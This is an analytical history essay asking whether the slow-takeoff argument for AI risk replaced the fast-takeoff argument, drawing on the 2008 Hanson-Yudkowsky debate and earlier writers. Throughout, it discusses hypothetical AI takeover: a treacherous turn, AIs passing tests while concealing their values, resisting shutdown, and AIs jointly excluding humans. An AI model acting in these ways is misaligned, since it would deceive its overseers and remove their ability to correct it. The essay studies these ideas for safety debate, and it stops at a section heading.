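# Did the slow-takeoff case for AI risk replace a refuted fast-takeoff argument?

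## The accusation and how dates can test it

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. In 2008 the best-known argument that AI could end in catastrophe assumed a fast takeoff, one so quick or abrupt that society cannot respond while it lasts. Its main proponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who defended it late that year in an exchange of blog posts with the economist Robin Hanson. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, by Dai and Crowley, catalogues the exchange. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed a version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Around 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano and several others argued that things could still go badly wrong without a sudden jump. Critics suspect that people worried about AI kept their conclusion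 and changed their reasons, but defenders answer that the reasons had been there all along.

Both arguments start from misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals other than those its makers intended. In the fast-takeoff argument, nobody has time to correct this. In the 2008 post *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky expected so little time mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces AI, so each gain speeds up the next. He compared it to a bond, whose returns add up linearly (y = m·t) if the investor's holding stays fixed, but grow exponentially (dy/dt = m·y, so y = e^(m·t)) if the investor reinvests them. He thought a self-improving AI would either run out of improvements quickly or explode, because a curve gentle enough for people to follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. Writers of the time called the explosion a hard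 takeoff, or "foom" where a single AI improves itself. In this argument, the AI that goes through it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. It may also have behaved well while it was weak and turned on people only once it was strong (Bostrom's "treacherous turn"), so its makers never see a small failure they could learn from. Tom Adamczewski, in *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (2019), traces each of these steps in Bostrom's book to the assumption of a discontinuous jump.

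The slow-takeoff argument relies on competition instead of a sudden jump in AI capability. Firms and governments hand increasing numbers of decisions to AI systems, because those that hold back to align their systems properly fall behind those that do not. The systems come to earn most of the money and run the most important companies. Eventually their decisions become too complex for people to judge, and nobody can correct any remaining gap between the systems' goals and human ones. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, gives roughly this argument in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019) and credits it to Christiano. Christiano's own *What failure looks like*, from the same year, describes a slow failure, in which machine learning serves whatever people can measure at the expense of what they want, and a sudden one, in which systems that have learned to seek influence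 break down all at once. No single AI has to lead, so the outcome can be multipolar, with many systems or owners holding power and none dominating. According to a reader's summary beneath Adamczewski's post, the gap that matters in the older argument is between the strongest AI and the next strongest, while in the newer one it is between AIs and people.

The accusation is that the worriers switched from the explosion argument to the competition argument when the explosion became hard to defend. Ngo stated the general principle that when a field's conclusions stay fixed while its reasons change, this is a "warning sign for motivated cognition", meaning reasoning that serves a belief one already wants to keep. The charge has a historical part (who believed what, when, and on what grounds) and a part about what such a change would prove. Dated texts bear only on the historical part and cannot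 show whether the slow-takeoff argument is sound.

### What "speed" runs together

A critic who says the fast-takeoff premise failed has to specify which premise, because people often mean different things by "fast" and "slow" takeoff. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* (Matthew Barnett, 2020) collects about a dozen definitions. Most of the differences between them concern calendar time, abruptness, locality, or whether AI itself does the improving.

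Bostrom defined takeoff speed by how long the takeoff lasts. A fast one takes minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Abruptness depends instead on the earlier trend. Katja Grace, a researcher who studies past technologies for clues about AI, measures a discontinuity by how many years of earlier progress would have produced the same improvement. Progress is continuous if it has no large jumps of this kind. A continuous takeoff can still be quick, and may even arrive sooner than an abrupt one. The LessWrong writer Raemon, in *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* (2024), points out that in a smooth takeoff AI already speeds up AI research during the early stages, whereas in a sharp one nobody seriously applies it to that work until near the end. The word "trend" is also somewhat ambiguous. As Barnett notes,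 someone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century would have got the nineteenth badly wrong.

Locality is how far the gains stay inside one project rather than spreading through the economy. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about locality, though their disagreement is easy to mistake for one about pace. Hanson thought machine intelligence could make the world economy double in a matter of months, but he denied that one project would outrun everyone else.

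The engineer Eric Drexler places recursive improvement on a scale according to who does the improving. At one end the whole world works to improve a system, and at the other a single system improves only itself, with negligible outside help. People have long used technology to make better technology, so some recursion already exists. Recursion also doesn't determine how fast progress is. One reader objected to *Hard takeoff* that m in Yudkowsky's equation can take any value, and that no particular value divides fast from slow. The objection is fair to the equation, which describes something like the present world economy when m is 0.03 a year. But Yudkowsky's case rested more on his claim that the returns would not stay so conveniently moderate. He also named causes of a jump that don't require self-improvement, such as an AI taking over thousands of poorly defended computers and suddenly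 having far more hardware.

So evidence against one kind of speed may not count against the others. A decade of steady gains on every benchmark would count against abruptness, but it would be weak evidence about whether the final stretch takes weeks or whether one company goes through it alone. The accusation holds only if the old argument depended on a premise that has since been refuted, and it is not obvious in advance that any single premise meets both conditions.

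### Christiano's definition in numbers

Christiano's 2018 definition is based on economic growth, which avoids the question of when a machine counts as "human-level". As Kokotajlo reports it, a takeoff is slow if a complete four-year doubling of world output comes before the first one-year doubling (and, similarly, an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one). Otherwise, the takeoff is fast.

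The growth rate g that doubles output in n years satisfies (1 + g)^n = 2, so g = 2^(1/n) − 1. This is about 19% a year for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. At 3%, a fairly ordinary rate for the world economy, output takes about 23 years to double. Over ten years, output grows by about a third at 3% a year, but to more than five and a half times its starting level at 19%. Growth at 19% is "slow" only compared with a fast takeoff. Under Bostrom's classification by duration, a takeoff of this kind is moderate if it lasts some years.

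The definition has historical precedents. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research group AI Impacts, searched estimates of world output since prehistory for times when it doubled in n years without having previously doubled in 4n years or less. He found one between 4000 and 3000 BC and, most likely, another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The figures for such remote times are rough, but a fast takeoff in Christiano's sense would be the first event of its type in about five thousand years.

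The definition does not capture smoothness, though readers often think it does. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* gives a simple model in which AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays fixed at 1, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output is also 1, because the total then goes from 2 to 4. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and the total was about 1.01. Output has grown by a factor of 1.98 in those four years, just short of the doubling that a slow takeoff requires. If AI output instead grows tenfold each year, the first one-year doubling starts when AI output is only an eighth of human output, after four years in which the whole economy has grown by about 12%. That is far too little growth for a slow takeoff, even though AI output follows a smooth exponential curve.

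Yudkowsky expected something even further from a slow takeoff. In his written exchange with Christiano (2021), he described his main scenario as economic growth of about 5% a year until everyone suddenly dies. He was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before the first one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system in a few days could count as that one-year doubling. He expected no warning from the economy, because regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker systems from changing it much. This view is compatible with the underlying technology improving in small steps.

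### Three accounts of the change

On the replacement account, people adopted slow-takeoff reasons to save a conclusion whose original premise had failed. On the continuity account, those reasons were there from the start and later received more emphasis. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* gives a mild version of the continuity account, in which the field lost some confidence in a discontinuous takeoff but kept its basic assumptions. On the turnover account, new people brought new reasons while the first proponents kept theirs. The blogger Scott Alexander lends this account some support in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, where he describes Christiano as heir to the gradualist position that Hanson had held against Yudkowsky. If he is right, the slow-takeoff case comes partly from the best-known opponent of the fast-takeoff argument, which would make it less likely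 that the case was devised to rescue that argument's conclusion.

Each account leads one to expect something different of the record.

| | Replacement | Continuity | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the later reasons appear in earlier texts? | No, or only as asides | Yes, as reasons for worry in their own right | Perhaps, but mainly in other people's texts |
| Did the same people write them? | Yes, after dropping the old reasons | Yes, alongside the old reasons | No |
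| Did the shift follow a refutation? | Yes, and fairly soon | Not necessarily | It followed the arrival of new people |
| Did the conclusion keep its strength? | Yes, despite the lost premise | Roughly, since other supports remained | It varies: founders stay as sure as before, newcomers often less so |

A conclusion that kept its full strength fits both replacement and continuity, so it cannot decide between them on its own. A conclusion that weakened is some evidence against replacement, because someone replacing a refuted argument would be trying to save its conclusion. Adamczewski noticed that Christiano and Grace, who dropped the discontinuity and kept misalignment as the source of danger, seemed undecided whether the harm they described would be an existential risk at all. Critics tend to overlook this. Different accounts can also be true of different people. Turnover may fit Christiano,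 while replacement may fit someone who argued for foom in 2008 and for gradual loss of control in 2019.

The row about earlier texts is the most informative. If an author gave a reason before the fast-takeoff premise came under serious attack, the author did not invent it to survive that attack. But people can mention a reason early and rely on it only years later, when they need it, so we also have to check how much weight it carried at the time. One way is to remove every sentence in the old text that depends on a fast takeoff and see whether the author still had grounds for alarm. For example, a remark that rival AI projects might cut corners on safety passes this test if the author thought the corner-cutting was dangerous in itself, but not if the only danger was that somebody careless would reach the intelligence explosion first.

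The absence of a reason from a text is weaker evidence than its presence. A publication date tells us only the latest time at which an author can have had an idea, and the idea may be much older. Adamczewski wrote his analysis in February 2019 and published it only later, as it stood, after colleagues had commented on drafts. In a small field where people share documents privately, a reason can circulate for some time before it appears in public. Its absence is therefore stronger evidence when the author was setting out the whole case and had room to include it.

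Authorship matters as much as date, because the accusation concerns why particular people kept believing something. Suppose that an economist with no interest in Yudkowsky's work had warned in 1995 that automated firms would slowly squeeze people out of control. The text would prove that the idea was available and that nobody had to invent it for the purpose in 2018, but not that Yudkowsky or Bostrom had read it, believed it, or would have been worried on that ground alone. Hanson's 2008 posts are a similar case. They contain a gradualist picture of AI, but he offered it as an objection to Yudkowsky's, and its later use by people worried about AI does not make it one of Yudkowsky's reasons. An outsider's text gains weight if the accused cite it with approval or if the outsider later joins them, though an outsider's joining supports the turnover account more than the continuity account. A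 commenter on Adamczewski's post suggested that something like this had happened, saying that there were surely people in 2010 who thought the main danger was bad people using AI, and that by 2019 more of them were "inside the fence".

A text by the accused themselves needs no such link, and it can count for or against them. In 2010, eight years before Christiano's definition, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that their institute aimed to reduce the risk of a catastrophe "resulting from an intelligence explosion".

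## What the 2008 debate used the fast-takeoff premise for

In that 2010 sentence, the explosion is the whole danger. It is harder to tell whether Yudkowsky would have worried without one, and the best evidence is his exchange with Hanson two years earlier. They argued from 12 November to mid-December 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky's institute published the posts in 2013 as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, with a summary by Kaj Sotala. The foreword presents the posts as a debate about whether AIs could improve themselves very quickly, which describes about half of it. Hanson and Yudkowsky also argued about who would share in the improvement, and each said something about what would happen to people if the gains did not stay in one place.

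### How gains compound inside one system

Yudkowsky's comparison with a bond had not settled what counted as recursion, so he tried again on 5 December in *Sustained Strong Recursion*. He wrote that reinvesting once does not count and that reinvesting a tiny share of one's earnings hardly does. His test for a strong feedback loop was to add resources from outside and see whether later growth speeds up. Intel's engineers used computers to design chips, but the loop was weak by this test, since he guessed that giving them computers from ten years in the future would cut the doubling time of computing power only from eighteen months to perhaps seventeen.

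He then supposed that the engineers were themselves software, running on the chips they designed. In suitable units, computer speed with human researchers is s = e^t after time t. If speed depends on y, the amount of thinking the researchers have done, then s = e^y. Faster chips make the software researchers think faster, so y grows at the rate s. This gives dy/dt = e^y, whose solution y = −ln(C − t) becomes infinite at the finite time C. The first doubling takes eighteen months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. Physical limits would stop this well short of infinity, and Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He used it only to show that a growth curve changes shape once the improvements apply to the researchers themselves. He thought better-designed minds would matter more than faster ones, but doubted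 that anyone could predict their course with mathematics.

Yudkowsky had other reasons for expecting a jump. In *Hard takeoff*, on 2 December, he treated the small anatomical difference between chimpanzees and people as weak evidence that general intelligence has a threshold. He also thought an AI could gain hardware suddenly. Our ancestors' brains grew fivefold in about five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes. Even if ten thousand times the computing power made the AI only ten times better at improving itself, all later self-improvement would run on the larger machine. He compared this to adding uranium to a pile, which can start a chain reaction without changing how the atoms behave. He expected the largest jump when an AI could do AI theory as well as its makers.

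A week later, in *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky reduced the case to slogans about computers doing the research, the steep slope from chimpanzees to people, and sudden access to hardware. He noted that any one of them could be enough for a hard takeoff, so an opponent who refuted one would still have to refute the others. But every route leads to a hard takeoff, and none describes how things could go wrong without one.

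The same post gives Yudkowsky's naive argument about pace. A 2 GHz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. He considered this a narrow range on a scale of orders of magnitude, and concluded that an AI that took off at all would probably do so in less than a week or more than a century. He also argued that a faster rival would overtake the slow one. His estimate of the timing assumes that the odds are spread evenly over orders of magnitude. An obvious reason to doubt this is that people do all the early work on an AI, and they work at human speed, as one reader objected in a comment on *Hard takeoff*.

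### Hanson's case from economic growth

Hanson opened the debate on 12 November with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves a set of tools that help to improve one another. It keeps the results to itself until it can suddenly emerge and dominate most industries. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build better computer tools and in 1968 demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Engelbart was right about many things, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. In *Friendly Teams*, on 15 November, Hanson concluded that making a tool effective usually takes thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart never had a strong feedback loop, because his inventions did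 little to make him a faster inventor.

On 4 December, in *Beware Hockey-Stick Plans*, Hanson argued that such loops are ordinary. A larger population produces more inventions, some of which support a larger population. Cheaper transport lets firms specialise, some of them in improving transport. A model with only two such factors can produce growth that accelerates to infinity. Real economies have dozens of interacting factors, and people tend to find the easy improvements first, so growth is usually steady and exponential. Hanson counted only three occasions in history when the world's growth rate had jumped.

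Hanson also estimated, on 10 December, that an AI going from insignificance to world domination would have to increase its capability by more than twenty orders of magnitude, which he put at about sixty doublings, within roughly a week. Yudkowsky rejected this calculation. He expected people to spend some years bringing an AI up to a critical point, after which it would improve by two to six orders of magnitude before it had nanotechnology. On this account, much of the progress towards a dangerous AI could be slow and visible, with rapid improvement only after the critical point.

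These disputes rested on a disagreement about what intelligence consists of. In *Wrapping Up* (7 December), Hanson divided a system into its architecture, the few features that everything else depends on, and its content, the many small parts that people can add or replace one at a time. He thought AI would improve mainly by accumulating content. Even twenty deep insights into architecture, each making a system twice as effective, would improve it only about a millionfold, which he considered nowhere near enough. He was sympathetic to Cyc, a project to give a computer a huge stock of common-sense knowledge. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was mostly architecture, and he wouldn't have feared Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon.

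### Why locality was the crux

Hanson's forecast was more dramatic than Scott Alexander suggests in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, which recalls him as expecting a gradual change like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Hanson did make that comparison, but on 7 December he wrote that past trends gave reason to watch for a transition, some time in the next century, in which the world's growth rate would rise by two or three orders of magnitude over several years. If output doubles every sixteen years, a hundredfold rise cuts the doubling time to about two months, and a thousandfold rise cuts it to under a week. Hanson guessed that the new economy would have a doubling time of between a week and a month. A government would struggle to keep up with this growth, even if no single project were responsible for it.

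So both men expected uncomfortably fast change, and Hanson said in the same post that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". They agreed on what would determine whether one competitor pulled far ahead of the others. On 16 November, in *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson had listed conditions that would let this happen, such as a design that depends on a few crucial choices, and conditions that would keep competitors close together, such as leaks, shared standards and ownership of each other's shares. Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added a few, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes its input.

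In *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, dated 3 December, Yudkowsky argued that the gains would stay local. If two AIs each form their own concept of an apple, whatever they then learn about apples is in effect in two different languages, even if they run the same code. AIs of different designs would find it harder still to trade knowledge, and he pointed out that the AI researchers of 2008 almost never bought ready-made knowledge for a new program. Improvements to an AI's own code would be about as hard to sell. An AI clever enough to translate another's improvements would already be able to do AI theory, and he expected the takeoff to have begun by then. Hanson answered on 6 December, in *Shared AI Wins*, that new technologies nearly always start in a confusing variety of forms and then settle on common standards. He argued that commercial developers have good reasons to share, even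 though visionaries at AI conferences go their own way.

The argument depended more on the takeoff being local than on its being fast. As Hanson summarizes Yudkowsky's fear in *Wrapping Up*, the AI goes from weak and unnoticed to irresistible within weeks, without a stage at which others could see it and still destroy it. It needs almost nothing from the rest of the world while it grows, so only its own values could give it a reason to treat people as more than raw material. Its behaviour while weak reveals little about what those values will be. A rapid takeoff shared among thousands of firms might also leave no time to react, but each AI would still depend on suppliers and customers and face rivals strong enough to punish it.

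On 11 December, in *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky said that the "core argument does not require one-week speed" and would still hold if takeoff took two years. Two years is well within the range he had called a narrow target two days earlier. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a *local* foom, and that keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but hardly unheard of. With a two-year takeoff, the argument needed one project to be far ahead and able to protect itself, and the exact speed had become fairly unimportant.

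Hanson saw much less danger in AI without locality, but he still saw some. An unsigned comment beneath *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, evidently his, gives a less than 1% chance that a single AI suddenly takes over and kills or enslaves everyone, and adds that even 1% is serious. On 15 December he said he approved of Yudkowsky working on the problem and objected only to people overestimating it and neglecting other futures as a result.

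### If the gains spread

Yudkowsky considered the non-local case in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, in the passage most relevant to the accusation that people worried about AI risk changed their reasons. He had just argued that AIs would not trade improvements, but he wrote that even if they did, and each AI got most of its improvements from others, "The humans are not out of the woods."

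Yudkowsky's reason was that people could not share in the improvements. Neurons would go on firing about a hundred times a second, and nobody could install an AI's new algorithm in a living brain. Humanity would be like a country that cannot receive investment or adopt new technology. Economists usually reply that even the least productive country has something to trade, because of comparative advantage. Yudkowsky answered that this ignores the work of training a poor worker and checking the results, which is part of why unemployment exists among humans. An AI would not spend what felt to it like a year explaining an idea to a person who would barely grasp it and then give a slow and probably wrong answer.

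He went further in a comment on 7 December, telling Hanson it was much easier to argue that AIs would not leave each other behind than that AIs as a group would not leave people behind. Unless the AIs happened to value people, he argued, they could all gain by agreeing to write "the statue-slow, defenseless, noncontributing humans out of the system". Two days later he gave this as the reason he feared "nonlocal AI fooms", meaning a whole economy of AIs improving together.

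One of Adamczewski's readers associated this gap between AIs and people with the newer argument, but Yudkowsky, the leading defender of the older one, had already described it in the middle of the 2008 debate. That is a serious problem for a strict replacement account. Yudkowsky's comment doesn't contain the whole 2018 argument, however. The AIs in it find that they can do without us, but he did not describe firms handing over decisions because their competitors had done so, or machine learning optimizing for what people can measure instead of what they want.

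If a fast takeoff means rapid improvement, most of the passage's reasoning does not need one. Yudkowsky was describing an economy that improves very rapidly, but people make bad trading partners in it because machines think so much faster than they do. This would be true even if the machines took fifty years to become so capable, although people would then have decades to do something about it. Yudkowsky did not separate fast improvement from fast thinking, and he did not need to, since he expected both.

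Hanson thought law would protect people in such a world. On 7 December he argued that AIs would need property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and would not want to endanger those rights by robbing humans. Two days later, in *Two Visions Of Heritage*, he expected even unproductive "ancients" to keep a tiny fraction of future income, which would be plenty in such a rich world. He thought AI developers should have to show that they could pay for any harm their creations did, perhaps through insurance, and that this liability would make them test carefully and slow down where necessary. He also saw some grounds for wider regulation of extremely destructive creatures, because a developer would not bear the full cost of a rebellion.

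Hanson himself had said that nobody would enforce a legal system that gave most of the future's income to a few ancients. Yudkowsky pressed him on this weak point, asking what would go through the minds of a poor majority of AIs as they rejected such a system, and how they would replace it. Hanson said he would consider writing a post about rebellion. The two also disagreed about how easily AIs could expropriate people without frightening one another. Yudkowsky thought AIs would have little trouble coordinating because they could inspect each other's source code. Hanson thought it far from easy to exterminate one class of owners while preserving the institutions that protected the rest. Both had little evidence beyond human history, and none of this depends on how long a takeoff lasts.

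One further objection did not depend on speed, and would apply equally to a change that took a thousand years. Hanson expected our descendants' values to keep changing as they competed and accumulated new habits. In a comment of 9 December, Yudkowsky asked what would be good about that future if almost nobody in it valued the things Hanson valued. If the answer was nothing, he said, Hanson had sketched "a universe empty of value", and people should take almost any risk to prevent it. But the objection is only a few sentences long, and Yudkowsky was challenging Hanson's picture of the future rather than making a forecast of his own. Hanson replied with the example of emulated human minds, running as software, who are only slightly upset at dying when other recent copies of them live on, and said that this did not seem terrible to him.

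Carl Shulman, who wrote two guest posts about brain emulation, also had a worry that arises only if there are *many* powers. In *Evolved Desires* (5 December), Hanson quoted him on what evolution would make competing lineages want. If a lineage values resources in direct proportion to their amount, it values a 1% chance of seizing the whole solar system exactly as much as a peaceful 1% share. With slightly better odds, it would prefer to fight. Hanson objected that success multiplies over many generations, so selection favours creatures that care about the logarithm of what they have. Because the logarithm falls without limit as holdings approach zero, such creatures would avoid a gamble that usually leaves them with nothing. Shulman answered that the reachable universe is finite, so a battle for the solar system might be close to the last one that mattered.

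Hanson said he was replying to confident claims by "Carl and others" that evolution would lead to terrible wars over the solar system. So at least one participant in 2008 had a theory of how a multipolar future could go badly, though it was about evolved competitors in general and did not depend on anyone having built a misaligned AI.

### A jump as a forecast and as a design load

Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* appeared the same year in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He had drafted it about two years earlier, and he had more room in it than in the debate with Hanson to say what he would do if he were wrong about the speed of takeoff.

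He first presents rapid improvement as a possibility, writing that an AI "might increase in intelligence extremely fast". Later in the chapter he makes a forecast: in his opinion, sharp jumps are likely and make up most of the probability. But he declines to give narrow confidence intervals, so he concludes that a safety strategy must not leave people worse off if no jump comes. He worries more about the opposite mistake, a strategy designed for slow-growing AIs that fails catastrophically when one of them grows fast. He presumes that an AI designed to stay safe through a sudden jump will also stay safe without one.

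The chapter also contains a plan for the slower case. Yudkowsky concentrates on making the first powerful AI safe, which he regards as the harder task, and adds that if there are no sharp jumps it should be possible to switch to making a majority of AIs safe. So before the debate he had already considered a future without foom, and thought there would still be work to do in it. He does not say how dangerous that future would be. His bridge comparison suggests that he saw it as an easier version of the same problem, which is roughly what Christiano and others came to doubt. Competition can stop people from using a safe design even when they have one.

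### Which claims need foom

The table sorts the main claims by asking what would be left of each if no single AI raced ahead of the world.

| Claim | Made by | Without foom |
|---|---|---|
| The values of the first self-improving AI settle everyone's future | Yudkowsky, 3 and 11 December | Fails, since other powers remain |
| Nobody gets a chance to stop the AI while it is weak but visible | Hanson's summary of Yudkowsky, 7 December | Fails, or needs an AI that hides |
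| An economy of AIs drops people from its legal system | Yudkowsky, 3 to 9 December | Stands, if AIs think much faster than people and don't value them |
| Drifting values leave a future with nothing good in it | Yudkowsky, 9 December | Stands |
| Rival lineages fight over the solar system | Shulman, quoted 5 December | Stands, and needs several powers |
| An AI gets the wrong goals by default | Yudkowsky, 3 and 11 December | Stands, but the amount of harm depends on the AI's power |
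| Testing cannot show that an AI's values are safe | Yudkowsky, 5 and 11 December | Unclear |
| A single mistake can be fatal | Yudkowsky, 3 and 11 December | Unclear |

The claim about goals was central to Yudkowsky's position. On 3 December he wrote that if people trained an AI to value happiness by rewarding it for pictures of smiling humans, it would turn the galaxy into tiny molecular smiley faces. The training goes wrong whether the AI takes a week or a century to become powerful. But the AI could transform the galaxy only if it became powerful enough and nobody stopped it, and foom was his usual explanation of how that would happen.

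It is harder to say whether the argument about testing depended on a fast takeoff. On 5 December Yudkowsky dismissed testing, saying that the context is "not i.i.d.", a statistical term meaning here that the conditions of the test differ from those in which the AI will later act. An AI's good behavior while people can switch it off doesn't show what it will do when they can't. Hanson asked why people could not watch AIs as they passed through near-human levels, slowing the work down as needed, and learn something about their later values. The published selection of comments ends with his question. Gradual improvement would make each test more like the next stage of use, but it would not help much against an AI that understood the test and behaved accordingly.

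Yudkowsky ruled out relying on "luck and later correction" when one error could mean instant death. He compared AI to a mass of plutonium whose output doubles in a tenth of a second, a comparison that depends on speed. A slow mistake can be just as impossible to correct if people have come to depend on the system that made it, but he did not argue this in the debate.

Yudkowsky said almost nothing about a takeoff that is both slow and widely shared. He answered the idea that people would have plenty of time by saying they could not count on it, which is a reason to prepare for a fast takeoff but tells us little about what he expected from a slow one. His silence is weak evidence, because Hanson was challenging him on foom and he had no duty to explain what he would believe without it. Still, it would have helped him to say that the danger was much the same at any speed. He made a similar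 argument about locality, granting Hanson a shared takeoff and insisting that people would lose anyway, but he never made it about pace. That suggests he either gave the slow case little weight or thought he had dealt with the rest of his argument elsewhere, and in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality* he does tell new readers that his views on what an AI would value should be clear "from all my other writing".

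## Arguments before 2008 that need no fast takeoff

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) is Yudkowsky's nearly book-length design for an AI that would help people and not harm them. He thought AIs might far surpass human ability "very quickly by the standards of human timescales", because they could improve themselves, add hardware and run on transistors, which are much faster than neurons. He therefore rejected any safeguard that works only while an AI has limited intelligence or believes something false. Like a safety engineer, he considered it "conservative" to assume that nobody could restrain an AI by force. One section is titled "Singularity-Safing" and subtitled "In Case of Singularity, Break Glass". The book shows that he planned for a fast takeoff, but people install fire alarms without expecting a fire, so it is poor evidence of how worried he would have been without one.

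The argument that depends on a fast takeoff dates back to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine that surpassed the cleverest person at every such activity would therefore set off what he called an "intelligence explosion". Good thought this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Without the explosion, people may have time to build another machine if the first turns out not to be docile. Other writers before the 2008 debate described dangers that do not depend on an intelligence explosion, although some of them assumed that machines would act or multiply very fast.

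### Machines with the wrong purpose

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that machines could be dangerous without being cleverer than people. He described checkers programs that learned from past games and, after ten to twenty hours of play, could beat the people who had programmed them. The programmers no longer fully understood how the programs reached their decisions. This was harmless in checkers, but Wiener thought that armies might well use learning machines to decide when to launch a push-button war. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game left out something the country wanted, the machine might win under those rules even as the country was destroyed.

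Wiener was concerned with how fast a machine acts, because people who find out too late what it is doing cannot stop it in time, even if they have the off switch. In his most ordinary example, a factory owner programs a bottle plant for maximum productivity and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The plant does not become more intelligent during those months, and the example does not require anyone else's technology to improve.

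Yudkowsky described a similar mistake in machines that learn their goals. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training simple machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then building the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky aimed his example of the molecular smiley faces at this proposal in a draft of his 2008 chapter. Hibbard objected that they would hardly fool a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replied on 6 June 2006 in *Re: Two draft papers*, a message to several mailing lists. He argued that supervised training produces a machine that correctly classifies most of the cases it has already met. A young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody ever corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, they vastly outnumber its makers' frowns. Greater intelligence does not help, because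 the AI uses it to pursue the goal it learned and has no reason to ask its makers to correct that goal.

Yudkowsky wrote this message more than two years before his debate with Hanson, and he mentions no takeoff speed in it. But when he says that it is "too late" once the AI is a superintelligence, he doesn't consider that there might be years in which the AI can already produce some false smiles and people can still correct it. Hibbard had revised his design in 2004 so that the machines would keep relearning what human happiness looks like, guided by the agreement of the people they recognized. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He is probably right if takeoff is sudden, since relearning takes time. In a slow takeoff, continual correction might work for years, and he would need another reason why it eventually fails, such as machines that conceal their errors or people who can no longer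 spot them.

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) describes a superintelligence that is told to solve a mathematical problem and turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. He explicitly assumed that its intellectual advantage would give it the power to do this. Early in 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any goal gives an AI reason to keep itself running, protect the goal from alteration and acquire resources. Even a chess-playing robot has reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot win games while it is off. This reasoning holds at any takeoff speed, but it concerns only what an AI would try to do, not whether it would succeed.

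### Growing dependence

Other writers imagined people losing control of machines even when nobody had given a machine the wrong purpose. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, who later wrote the novel *Erewhon*. Butler thought usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shapes animals. In his account, people give machines more power to regulate themselves every day, and more people spend their lives tending machines, but nobody ever decides to give up control.

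Butler expected this to take ages, and thought people would end up being to machines what horses and dogs are to people. People would probably be better off than before, because the machines would need them for maintenance and for making new machines. He still called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if this was impossible, human servitude had already begun. The letter is at least half a joke, but some people took the mechanism it describes seriously.

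Alan Turing referred to Butler in 1951, in one of two talks for BBC radio. He thought that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip people, since they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage. In the other talk he said that this danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, and the harm he mentioned was that people would feel greatly humbled. The talks are doubtful evidence of an early slow-takeoff argument, because Turing expected the final stage to be quick, although he gave no argument that the machines would redesign themselves. Historians also disagree about how far he was joking.

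Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a more definite timetable in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). He compared the best computer-controlled robots of the day with simple invertebrates, and expected enough computing power for reptile-like senses and movement within the decade and for robots that learn like mammals over the next half century. In his book *Mind Children* (1988), he had already described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants, which would take over from biological people much as children take over from their parents. Moravec welcomed this, but people who do not see robots as their descendants can read the same forecast as a slow extinction.

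The closest match to the later argument about dependence is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. He argued that people would let machines make more and more decisions because the machines made better ones. Eventually the decisions needed to keep society running would be too complex for people to make, and by then turning the machines off would amount to suicide. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, came across the passage in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, found it disturbing, and quoted it in his April 2000 *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*.

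Ngo's 2019 version of the slow-takeoff argument ends in much the same way. But Kaczynski's passage doesn't include the competition that puts anyone who holds back at a disadvantage, and he did not assume that the machines would have goals their makers didn't share. In his account, people lose control even if every decision is good.

### Competition

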